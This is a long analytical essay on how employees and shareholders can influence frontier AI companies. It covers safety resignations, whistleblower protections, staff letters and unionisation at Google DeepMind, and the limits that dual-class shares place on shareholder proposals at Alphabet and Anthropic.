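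The table also leaves out nearly everybody who quit without becoming known. *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) lists Coxon and nine others who resigned with warnings, but a journalist can list only people whose warnings were reported. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Few of those departures made international news. CNN (2026) described another wave in February 2026, when Sharma and Hitzig left within days of each other, and 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported both departures together.

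A reasonable guess is that 40 to 60 people have left frontier companies since 2023 at least partly over safety. Four drew worldwide attention: Hinton, Leike, Coxon and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who left in the same week as Leike. That puts the chance of a departure drawing such attention between about 1 in 15 and 1 in 10. But Hinton and Sutskever were already famous, and Leike led a well-known team. For someone as little known as Coxon was, the chance seems closer to 1 in 50.

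In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) attributes Coxon's success mainly to timing. Lambert argues that earlier warnings failed to catch on because the public was less receptive. By September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had led people outside the industry to think AI might affect them. Lambert adds that fear is a simple story and sells well.

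Lambert also thinks preparation helped. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety campaigners beforehand to spread his posts. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination, and he doesn't think anyone involved, including Coxon, knew how far the posts would spread. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he had no reason to make the message look good.

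paddo gives more weight to the endorsements, because one person's claim became far more credible when senior colleagues confirmed it. They surely helped, but Hubinger had made similar statements since at least 2022 without causing a stir. Lichtenberg points to the growing hostility to data centres, and to research on how a belief can spread simply because people keep hearing it. Lambert's account fits the evidence best, since the message had hardly changed and the circumstances had.

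It also implies that something else would probably have set off a similar reaction before long, and that Coxon brought it forward by some weeks or months. Even that could be valuable two months before an election. A researcher who did the same in a quiet month, without a newspaper ready to run the story, would probably achieve much less.

Some people have more influence through their work after resigning than through the resignation itself. Kokotajlo's departure attracted modest attention at first. He then founded a forecasting group and co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI escapes human control, which Vice President JD Vance said he had read. Former employees can spend years writing, testifying or advising with a credibility that few outsiders have, although their knowledge of the newest models soon goes out of date.

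### Whistleblowing and the law

A whistleblower reports a specific danger or breach of the rules, usually with evidence. Whistleblowing needs much less luck than going viral does, because a single regulator can open an investigation on the basis of one document. Coxon gave his opinion of an industry and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law, so he was a whistleblower only in the loose sense that headlines used.

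Piper revealed that OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even through general criticism, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to give up shares worth about $1.7 million. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

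This is one of the clearest concessions on record, because OpenAI acted within days, the admission was embarrassing, and no new law or market change offers another explanation. Credit goes to Piper, the former employees who talked to her and the current employees who were angry at what they read. Kokotajlo's share is large, because someone who gives up most of his wealth to speak is hard to dismiss. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

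In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal.

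Legislators have since filled part of that gap.

| Place | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate |
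| United States as a whole | Depends on the law, but mostly employees | Breaches of existing law, such as securities fraud | The relevant agency, and under some laws a supervisor |
| European Union | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |

California's protection took effect in January 2026. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The main limits are which employees the act covers and where they can speak. Coxon worked on pretraining and posted on X, so he probably would have met neither condition. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of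 the law to the government or to a manager.

No US federal statute specifically protects people who report AI dangers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would cover reports of serious AI risks even if the company had broken no law. For now, securities law may be the most useful federal protection. It forbids companies to stop staff from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Commission can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of a large penalty. A company that exaggerated the quality of its safety testing to investors might be committing fraud. Staff of publicly traded companies have further federal protection if they report fraud against shareholders.

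The European rules are broader. The AI Act extended the EU's general whistleblower law to breaches of the act from August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office runs an online tool for anonymous reports. The law can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that takes action against a whistleblower has to prove that it had another reason. But most frontier researchers work in California or London, so relatively few can rely on these protections.

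### What it costs the person

Lost equity is often the largest cost of leaving. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of the shares they were granted. Coxon says in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left after four months, so he got none. He kept his shares in OpenAI. An engineer three years into a four-year grant has already earned most of it and loses less by leaving, but may have become used to the salary.

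People who leave also lose the ability to see the next model's test results or object in the meeting that approves its release, and they must still keep the company's trade secrets. A foreign researcher on an American work visa generally has up to 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. Leaving can also draw public criticism. Critics went through the details of Coxon's account and personal life and argued about how long he had worked at Anthropic, though Lambert thought he had acted in good faith.

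Bearing this cost makes a person more credible, which partly makes up for it. Coxon could tell Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Neither a current employee nor someone who leaves for a better-paid job at a rival can say that.

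## Organising among AI company employees

When one engineer resigns, the company hires the next-best candidate and loses little, but if many resign together, there may not be enough good candidates to replace them. Suppose again that 2,000 researchers and engineers contribute equally to a company's progress. If one leaves and the replacement does 95% of the same work, the delay is about 13 minutes a year. If 200 leave at once and new hires can do only half of their work, the delay is about 18 days a year, or 2 hours 11 minutes for each person who left. These figures are invented, but they show how resigning together could make each departure cause ten times as much delay.

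Few campaigns get as far as a mass resignation. Staff usually sign a letter, and managers have to guess how many signers would take further action.

| Case | Demand | Signatures and share of staff | Credible threat | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a Pentagon drone-footage contract | About 4,000 (5%) | More resignations, after at least 12 | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 |
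| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | More than 700 (over 90%) | Jobs for everyone at Microsoft | Altman returned within five days | He is still chief executive |
| Protests over Google's Israeli cloud contract, 2024 | End the contract | Sit-ins by a few dozen people (under 0.1%) | Disruption for a day | Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people | No concession |
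| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | About 800 at Google (0.4%) and 100 at OpenAI (1%) | None stated | OpenAI tightened one clause; Google later signed a looser deal | Outsiders can't check |
| Letter against classified work, Google, 2026 | Refuse all classified Pentagon work | About 1,000 (0.5%) | None stated | Google signed the deal | No concession |
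| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | US government support for tools to slow AI development | More than 1,300 (about 4% at three companies) | None needed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Too early to tell |

Most Google employees don't work on frontier AI, so the company's percentages understate how common these views are among the people who build the models.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

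Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

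The case does well on the first three checks. Google made its decision about two months after the petition became public. Its cloud chief, Diane Greene, reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, an awkward admission for an executive. Amazon and Microsoft, where protests were smaller, kept competing for Pentagon work. So the staff deserve most of the credit for the decision.

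Conceding also cost Google fairly little. The Next Web puts the contract at a few million dollars, although internal emails that reporters obtained at the time contained projections of up to $250 million a year if the work grew. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Google's part. This almost entirely cancelled the gain for employees who wanted the Pentagon to go without the software, but not for those who wanted Google out of the drone programme.

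Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted six years and eight months. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. By December 2022 it had won a share of a $9 billion successor contract. In February 2025 it removed the language on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and a blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis cited global competition for leadership in AI. Google could make this change on its own because it had never signed an agreement with its staff.

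### How OpenAI's staff brought back Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

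Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to resign believable. They could have gone on doing much the same work, with the same colleagues, at a company that already had rights to OpenAI's technology. The board could not have replaced 700 people, so new hires would have offset almost none of the loss.

Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) mentions the episode as a sign that employees can significantly influence management. It is weaker evidence that they could make OpenAI change course. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and staff stood to lose a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The letter helped restore the existing management against a board with little outside support. Employees who wanted slower development would be unlikely to get job offers from the company's largest investor, as staff did here.

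Employees could try to make a credible threat without such an offer. For example, they could promise to resign if the company crosses a stated line, with the promise becoming binding only once 300 people have made it, so that the first signers don't have to act alone. The hard part is choosing the line, because managers can argue that they haven't crossed a vague one, and few people will give up millions of dollars in shares over a minor breach.

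### Dismissals over Google's Israeli contract

Google and Amazon have shared a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus, since 2021. In April 2024, employees who opposed it held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where some occupied the office of the head of the cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in total. Organisers said that some of those dismissed had only been standing nearby, which Google denied.

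The protesters had much less to threaten Google with than the Maven signers. Google could replace 50 people out of about 180,000, and the dismissals made protest riskier for everyone who stayed. A larger share of staff signed a letter at Google DeepMind in May 2024, when nearly 200 people, around 5% of the unit, asked Google to end its military contracts. Three months later, Time magazine reported that they had received no meaningful response.

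### Two letters about the Pentagon in 2026

The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" began in February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same demands. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, the letter argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. A public list of names was meant to reduce that fear by showing staff and managers at each company where people at the other stood.

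The open letter had just over 200 verified signatures on its first Thursday evening and more than 450, about half of them anonymous, when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Its organisers came from outside the AI companies. That Friday, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would keep the same limits as Anthropic. Hours later, he announced a looser deal, which he then had to rework. OpenAI's staff probably deserve a good part of the credit for the new surveillance clause.

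Google's staff had less success. In late April, more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified Pentagon work. They argued that Google can't see how anyone uses its models on a network cut off from the internet, so it can't enforce limits there. Within days, Google signed a deal for "any lawful purpose" and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

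The letter had a quarter as many signatures as the Maven petition, from a workforce more than twice as large. But refusing classified work had also become harder for Google. In 2026 it meant giving up a market worth tens of billions of dollars, the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing, and Google's main rivals had already accepted similar terms. A petition with 4,000 names might have failed too, so the letter's failure isn't strong evidence that Google's employees have lost their power.

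OpenAI and Google both signed Pentagon deals over their employees' objections. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that Google's terms lack even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have obtained. Google's deal also requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI faced a customer boycott and several days of hostile headlines along with its staff letter, whereas Google faced much less of either. A staff letter may therefore achieve more when the public is angry about the same thing, though two companies are a very small sample.

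A signature is still far more likely to be decisive than a cancelled subscription. Suppose a letter could draw anywhere from 0 to 4,000 names, with every total equally likely, and there is a one in ten chance that some number of names in that range would change the company's decision. Each signature has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being decisive, close to the chance that one vote decides an evenly matched House race. Signing is riskier than voting, and a third of those who signed the April letter at Google withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

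### What "Pacing the Frontier" proves

Company leaders supported a larger letter that summer, "Pacing the Frontier". Published on 28 July, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

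The letter asked nothing of the signers' employers, so it can't show that staff forced a concession from them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. On 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. OpenAI's change of tone followed the security breach at Hugging Face, which Altman said he had felt "viscerally". Employees may have persuaded their managers in private before any of this, but the letter isn't evidence that they did.

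The open letter is better evidence of what people at these companies think. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% across the three. The Google figure is too high because it comes from dividing signers from all of Google by a headcount of about 10,200, which can only be DeepMind's. One signer, for instance, works on security for media customers of Google's cloud business.

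At OpenAI, about 350 people signed the letter, compared with roughly 100 for "We Will Not Be Divided" in February. The subject was different, but the executives' approval must have helped. Even so, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list from the first day, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) chose to be anonymous. If that many signers hide their names on a letter their own executives have signed, many employees who agree with a letter their executives oppose will not sign it.

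The mild wording helped the letter attract so many people. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one. Mowshowitz thinks the letter's statement was about the strongest that so many senior people would sign. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". Jacob Coxon signed it, then six weeks later resigned from Anthropic and asked for considerably more.

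The letter had some early success as lobbying. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it within a week and cited the warnings of "the people building" AI tools (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026)). It probably helped that staff signed alongside executives, because legislators might have dismissed the executives alone as self-interested. An ordinary engineer's signature added little to this effect, much as the 90,000th name adds little to a public statement.

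### The union vote at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have sought union recognition, which would be more binding than a letter. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed the bid, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The union hasn't said how many members that was, and DeepMind's staff as a whole didn't vote, so the result is weak evidence of what most of them want.

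The workers wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel and to restore the weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right of individual workers to refuse projects on moral grounds. The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Google's Gemini models.

Google declined on 20 May to recognise the Communication Workers Union and its partner, Unite, but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks went badly, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles recognition disputes in Britain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). They want it to confirm that they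 have enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. A union official accused managers of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith. By 1 December the ballot had not taken place.

One employee's vote on whether DeepMind should have a union would count for a lot. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that 1,200 employees would be eligible and that a majority of those voting would decide the result. If 600 vote, and the forecast is an even split with a standard error of 10 percentage points in the margin, each vote has about a 1 in 150 chance of changing the outcome.

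The union's powers after winning are less certain. DeepMind's lawyers argue that it could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. They have a strong case, because Britain's statutory procedure obliges an employer to negotiate on pay, hours and holidays, and leaves everything else to agreement. The law also protects strikes only when they are mainly about workplace matters, so a strike against a military contract might not be protected. A right to refuse certain projects stands a better chance than a ban on selling to armies, because it concerns what an employee has to do at work.

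The campaign may already have had some effect. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher and union supporter, resigned and published her employment agreement, which barred staff for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind is now considering changing those clauses, including for people who have already signed them, according to Steinhorn, whose article is openly sympathetic to the union. If it does, it will be making the same concession OpenAI made in 2024, for much the same reason.

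Unions are also getting easier access to staff. Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### What American labour law protects

Most frontier researchers work in the United States, where the main law on workplace organising is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer can't lawfully dismiss engineers for jointly complaining about pay, workload or layoffs.

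In July 2026, 4,500 Google workers petitioned for protection against layoffs, a safer kind of demand to make (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026)). More than four times as many people signed the petition as signed the classified-work letter, so demands about jobs may also be easier to organise around.

Labor law protects demands about a company's products or customers less than demands about working conditions. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees can campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, such as the minimum wage, but that the law doesn't cover campaigns too loosely connected to their interests as employees. A letter telling Google not to sell Gemini to the Pentagon might therefore be unprotected. A letter asking that nobody be punished for declining military work is much closer to an ordinary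 complaint about working conditions. The president appoints the members of the National Labor Relations Board, which applies the National Labor Relations Act, so the interpretation of the law also changes between administrations.

Even if its employees unionise, an American company has to bargain only over wages, hours and other terms of employment. It can refuse to discuss which models it trains or who buys them. It can also permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions, although it can't formally fire them, and they keep a claim to jobs that open up later.

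Two further limits matter in AI companies. The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. The directors and vice presidents who signed Google's letter therefore probably had no protection, although their names made the letter harder to ignore. The act also doesn't protect every form of protest. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that workers who had occupied a factory lost its protection, which is a bad precedent for employees who hold a sit-in in an executive's office.

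California's labour code also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, but it is unclear how far that covers a protest against the employer's own contracts. Where no such law applies, an American company can usually dismiss someone for almost any reason.

### Whether staff are losing their bargaining power

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 that researchers are scarce enough to make AI companies negotiate with them. DeepMind employees similarly told Steinhorn that the company worries about people leaving and has had no layoffs in years, and that new hires struggle to catch up because the technology changes so fast.

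Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune she thinks staff have less influence now than they did then. She points to layoffs, cost-cutting and managers' hope that AI will replace engineers. She also says Google learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. One DeepMind researcher said some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter against classified work. Some of the fall in signatures since 2018 may therefore reflect how few people saw the letter.

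JS Tan, who spent years trying to unionise technology companies, dates the decline in tech workers' leverage to 2022. Before then, an engineer who disliked an employer could quickly find another, so companies tried to keep staff happy. Rising interest rates then made companies less generous, and Tan says many executives came to see their own employees' activism as a threat. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), he says companies deliberately targeted groups such as AI ethics teams for layoffs. His co-author, Clarissa Redwine, thinks organising was weakest in 2024 and early 2025 and has since revived, mostly over AI.

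The two sides are partly talking about different workers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employs nearly 200,000 people, most of whom write software or sell advertising, and jobs in those fields have become harder to find. At most a few thousand people know how to train a frontier model, and companies still compete fiercely for them. Gemini's researchers would therefore be harder to replace than most Google employees, though a campaign among them would have far fewer members than one across the whole company.

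For a strike to give scarce staff leverage, it must also hurt the company. Tan and Redwine cite technology workers at the New York Times, who walked out on Election Day but failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations. Liguori believes AI companies couldn't withstand a strike because their systems need constant maintenance. But a chatbot would probably keep answering questions for a good while after its engineers stopped work. A strike by researchers would mainly delay the next model, which might not hurt the company for weeks.

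Automation could shorten the delay. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If all of OpenAI's researchers had walked out in October, the agents could have kept up at most 46% of that kind of work. The real share would be lower, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and a strike would leave nobody to choose them or check the results.

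The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An engineer who writes that code would therefore be much harder to replace during a strike than one who monitors training runs.

For now, automation may even make losing one researcher hurt the company more. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. If that researcher leaves, their AI agents sit idle until a colleague takes them over. But a colleague can probably do that within days, whereas training a new hire takes months. So each researcher who stays gets more done, and the company needs fewer of them.

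The trend in AI capabilities favours the companies over their employees. In its November 2026 report on AI research abilities, METR found that the length of task AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. Another year at that rate would bring the figure to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers. Much research work is messier, so employees' bargaining power should decline more slowly than task length grows.

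OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable, and OpenAI's target supports their argument about timing. It also makes it more important to get concessions in writing. Google kept its weapons pledge only while it suited the company, but it would find it harder to withdraw a right of refusal written into employment contracts, even after it needed those employees less.

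## Owning shares in AI companies

At most companies that train frontier models, the founders, a trust or a foundation hold the deciding votes, which limits the influence citizens can gain by owning shares. Owning shares would otherwise seem a more direct route to influence than working at the company, because shareholders elect the directors who can dismiss managers, while employees can only press managers.

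### How a proposal reaches the ballot

A listed American company holds an annual meeting where shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and other business. Most shareholders vote in advance, using a proxy statement the company sends them. Since 1942, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 14a-8 has let shareholders put their own proposals in that statement at the company's expense.

To submit a shareholder proposal, a person must have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. People can't pool their shares to reach these amounts. Each person can submit one proposal a year, of up to 500 words, and must offer to meet the company to discuss it. The company then prints the proposal with the board's reply, negotiates its withdrawal, or claims one of 13 grounds for leaving it out, for example that it concerns ordinary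 business.

Most shareholder proposals are requests, because the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, makes the board responsible for running the business, and a company can exclude a proposal that would take over that job. A majority vote is therefore usually advisory, though boards sometimes follow it. Shareholder campaigns helped persuade Netflix to have its directors stand for election every year (Raimonde, 2026, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*). Votes on directors and on some bylaw changes are binding.

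A single shareholder who files a proposal can oblige the company to respond, even if few others vote for it. In 2026 an investment firm acting for two clients filed a proposal on data privacy at Google's parent, Alphabet. The proposal got only 6% of the vote, but the board had to defend the company's privacy practices in writing to every shareholder.

### How AI proposals have fared

Shareholder support for AI proposals is low and falling. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% the next year and 7.6% in 2026.

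The highest share of the vote was 18.4%, for a proposal that Amazon report how data centres and AI would affect its climate targets. The lowest was 0.001%, for a proposal that Amazon set up an AI advisory council focused on workers. That proposal probably got so few votes because somebody raised it at the meeting itself, after nearly everyone had voted.

Part of the fall since 2024 may come from a change in the mix of proposals. The three companies had fewer than ten AI proposals in 2024, so one or two popular ones could have raised the average. The largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have also reduced their support for environmental and social proposals.

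Shareholder proposals about AI do about as well as similar proposals. *The 2026 Proxy Season*, by Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, counted 20 AI proposals across all American companies, with median support of about 10% and no majorities. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*, by McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, reports that shareholders passed 13 of the 334 proposals they voted on in the year to June 2026. All 13 concerned corporate governance, such as how long directors serve.

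### Why Alphabet's other shareholders can't win

Many technology companies have dual-class shares, which give founders far more votes per share than ordinary investors get. Alphabet has a third class with no votes. The share counts come from Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the meeting's results.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Share of all votes |
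|---|---|---|---|
| A (traded as GOOGL) | 5.82 billion | 1 | 41.1% |
| B (held mostly by insiders, not traded) | 0.84 billion | 10 | 58.9% |
| C (traded as GOOG) | 5.46 billion | 0 | 0% |

A person who owns only Class C shares, which Google also uses to pay its staff, can neither vote nor file a proposal.

In June 2026, two investors asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share within seven years. Glass Lewis reports that 31.2% of votes supported the proposal and that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 52.9% of the voting power. Turnout was 91.3%. If the founders cast all their votes against, support among everyone else was

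$$\frac{0.312 \times 91.3}{91.3 - 52.9} = \frac{28.5}{38.4} \approx 74\%$$

That figure is slightly too low because the turnout includes 580 million votes that brokers could not cast on this proposal without instructions from their clients. Alphabet leaves these out when it calculates support, and without them turnout was 87.2%. The company's filing also gives Page 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, or 52.7% together. With these corrections, support among shareholders other than the founders was about 79%.

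*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gets its 96% figure by removing every Class B vote, not only the founders'. The investors behind the proposal used the same method to claim 98% support in 2025. The method assumes that all Class B holders voted against the proposal, which nobody outside the company can check because Alphabet doesn't publish results by class. If the Class B holders other than the founders had all voted in favour, support among Class A shares would have been about 74%. Class A support was therefore between 74% and 96%, which is a large majority even at the low end.

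It made no difference to the result, because the founders had about 60% of the votes cast and the proposal would have failed even if everybody else had supported it. For an ordinary shareholder, p was zero. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also has a majority, with 60.8% of the votes. Alphabet's board defends the arrangement, saying it protects the company from short-term pressure and lets it pursue large projects such as AI. An investor who wants faster AI development might agree.

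Any influence has to come through signalling, and there is little evidence of such influence so far. In October 2025 Alphabet set up a board committee on risk and compliance, which the board later cited when it opposed a proposal for more oversight of AI. The vote on that proposal can't have led to the committee, which was set up about seven months earlier.

The founders' votes can also keep a proposal off future ballots. A company may exclude a proposal that got less than 5% support in its latest vote if shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years, less than 15% if twice, or less than 25% if three or more times. A proposal on the data Alphabet uses to train AI got about 12% in both 2025 and 2026, although support outside Class B was an estimated 38%. Alphabet could therefore exclude it in 2027. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal can return that year,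 but overlooks the 15% threshold after a second vote.

### The SEC's withdrawal

Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal normally asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed. The staff then stopped judging nearly all such requests, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown, but still sent a letter of no objection to any company that declared it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. In August 2026 they stopped sending those letters too, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* by Keel, May and colleagues. A company must still explain its reasons to the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement.

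Across the market, companies don't seem to have excluded proposals much more often, but Amazon is an exception. In 2025 it tried to exclude 12 proposals. The SEC's staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four reached the ballot. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

A shareholder who disagrees with a company's decision to exclude a proposal now has to sue, and six did so in the 2026 proxy season. The threat of a lawsuit makes some companies cautious, but a person with $2,000 of shares can rarely afford one.

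In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law (SEC 2026). If it does, state law and each company's own documents would determine whether shareholders could put proposals on the ballot. McRitchie (2026), who campaigns for the rule, points out in *Lobby Day* that boards can often change those documents without a shareholder vote. He reports that the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 proxy season.

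The SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $49,000 per proposal. For the ten proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot, the savings would total about $490,000, or roughly two minutes of the company's 2025 profit. The legal argument for rescission is stronger, because a court could accept it regardless of the rule's cost or usefulness.

### What Anthropic's public shareholders can decide

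Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let the public buy shares but gave them almost no control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, has its own class. The co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

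The other shareholders together therefore have 49.9% of the vote on those matters, so the founders can outvote them all. The founders' hold is also firmer than Page and Brin's in one respect, because Page and Brin lose votes when they sell Class B shares, whereas Anthropic's founders can give away most of their wealth and keep the 50.1%. They lose it only once fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days.

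The trust's position would then become more important. Its trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Public shareholders don't choose the trustees or the founders.

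Shareholders could file proposals, but the rule that allows this may no longer exist by the time they qualify. Somebody who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, must wait until November 2027, and somebody who bought $2,000 must wait until November 2029.

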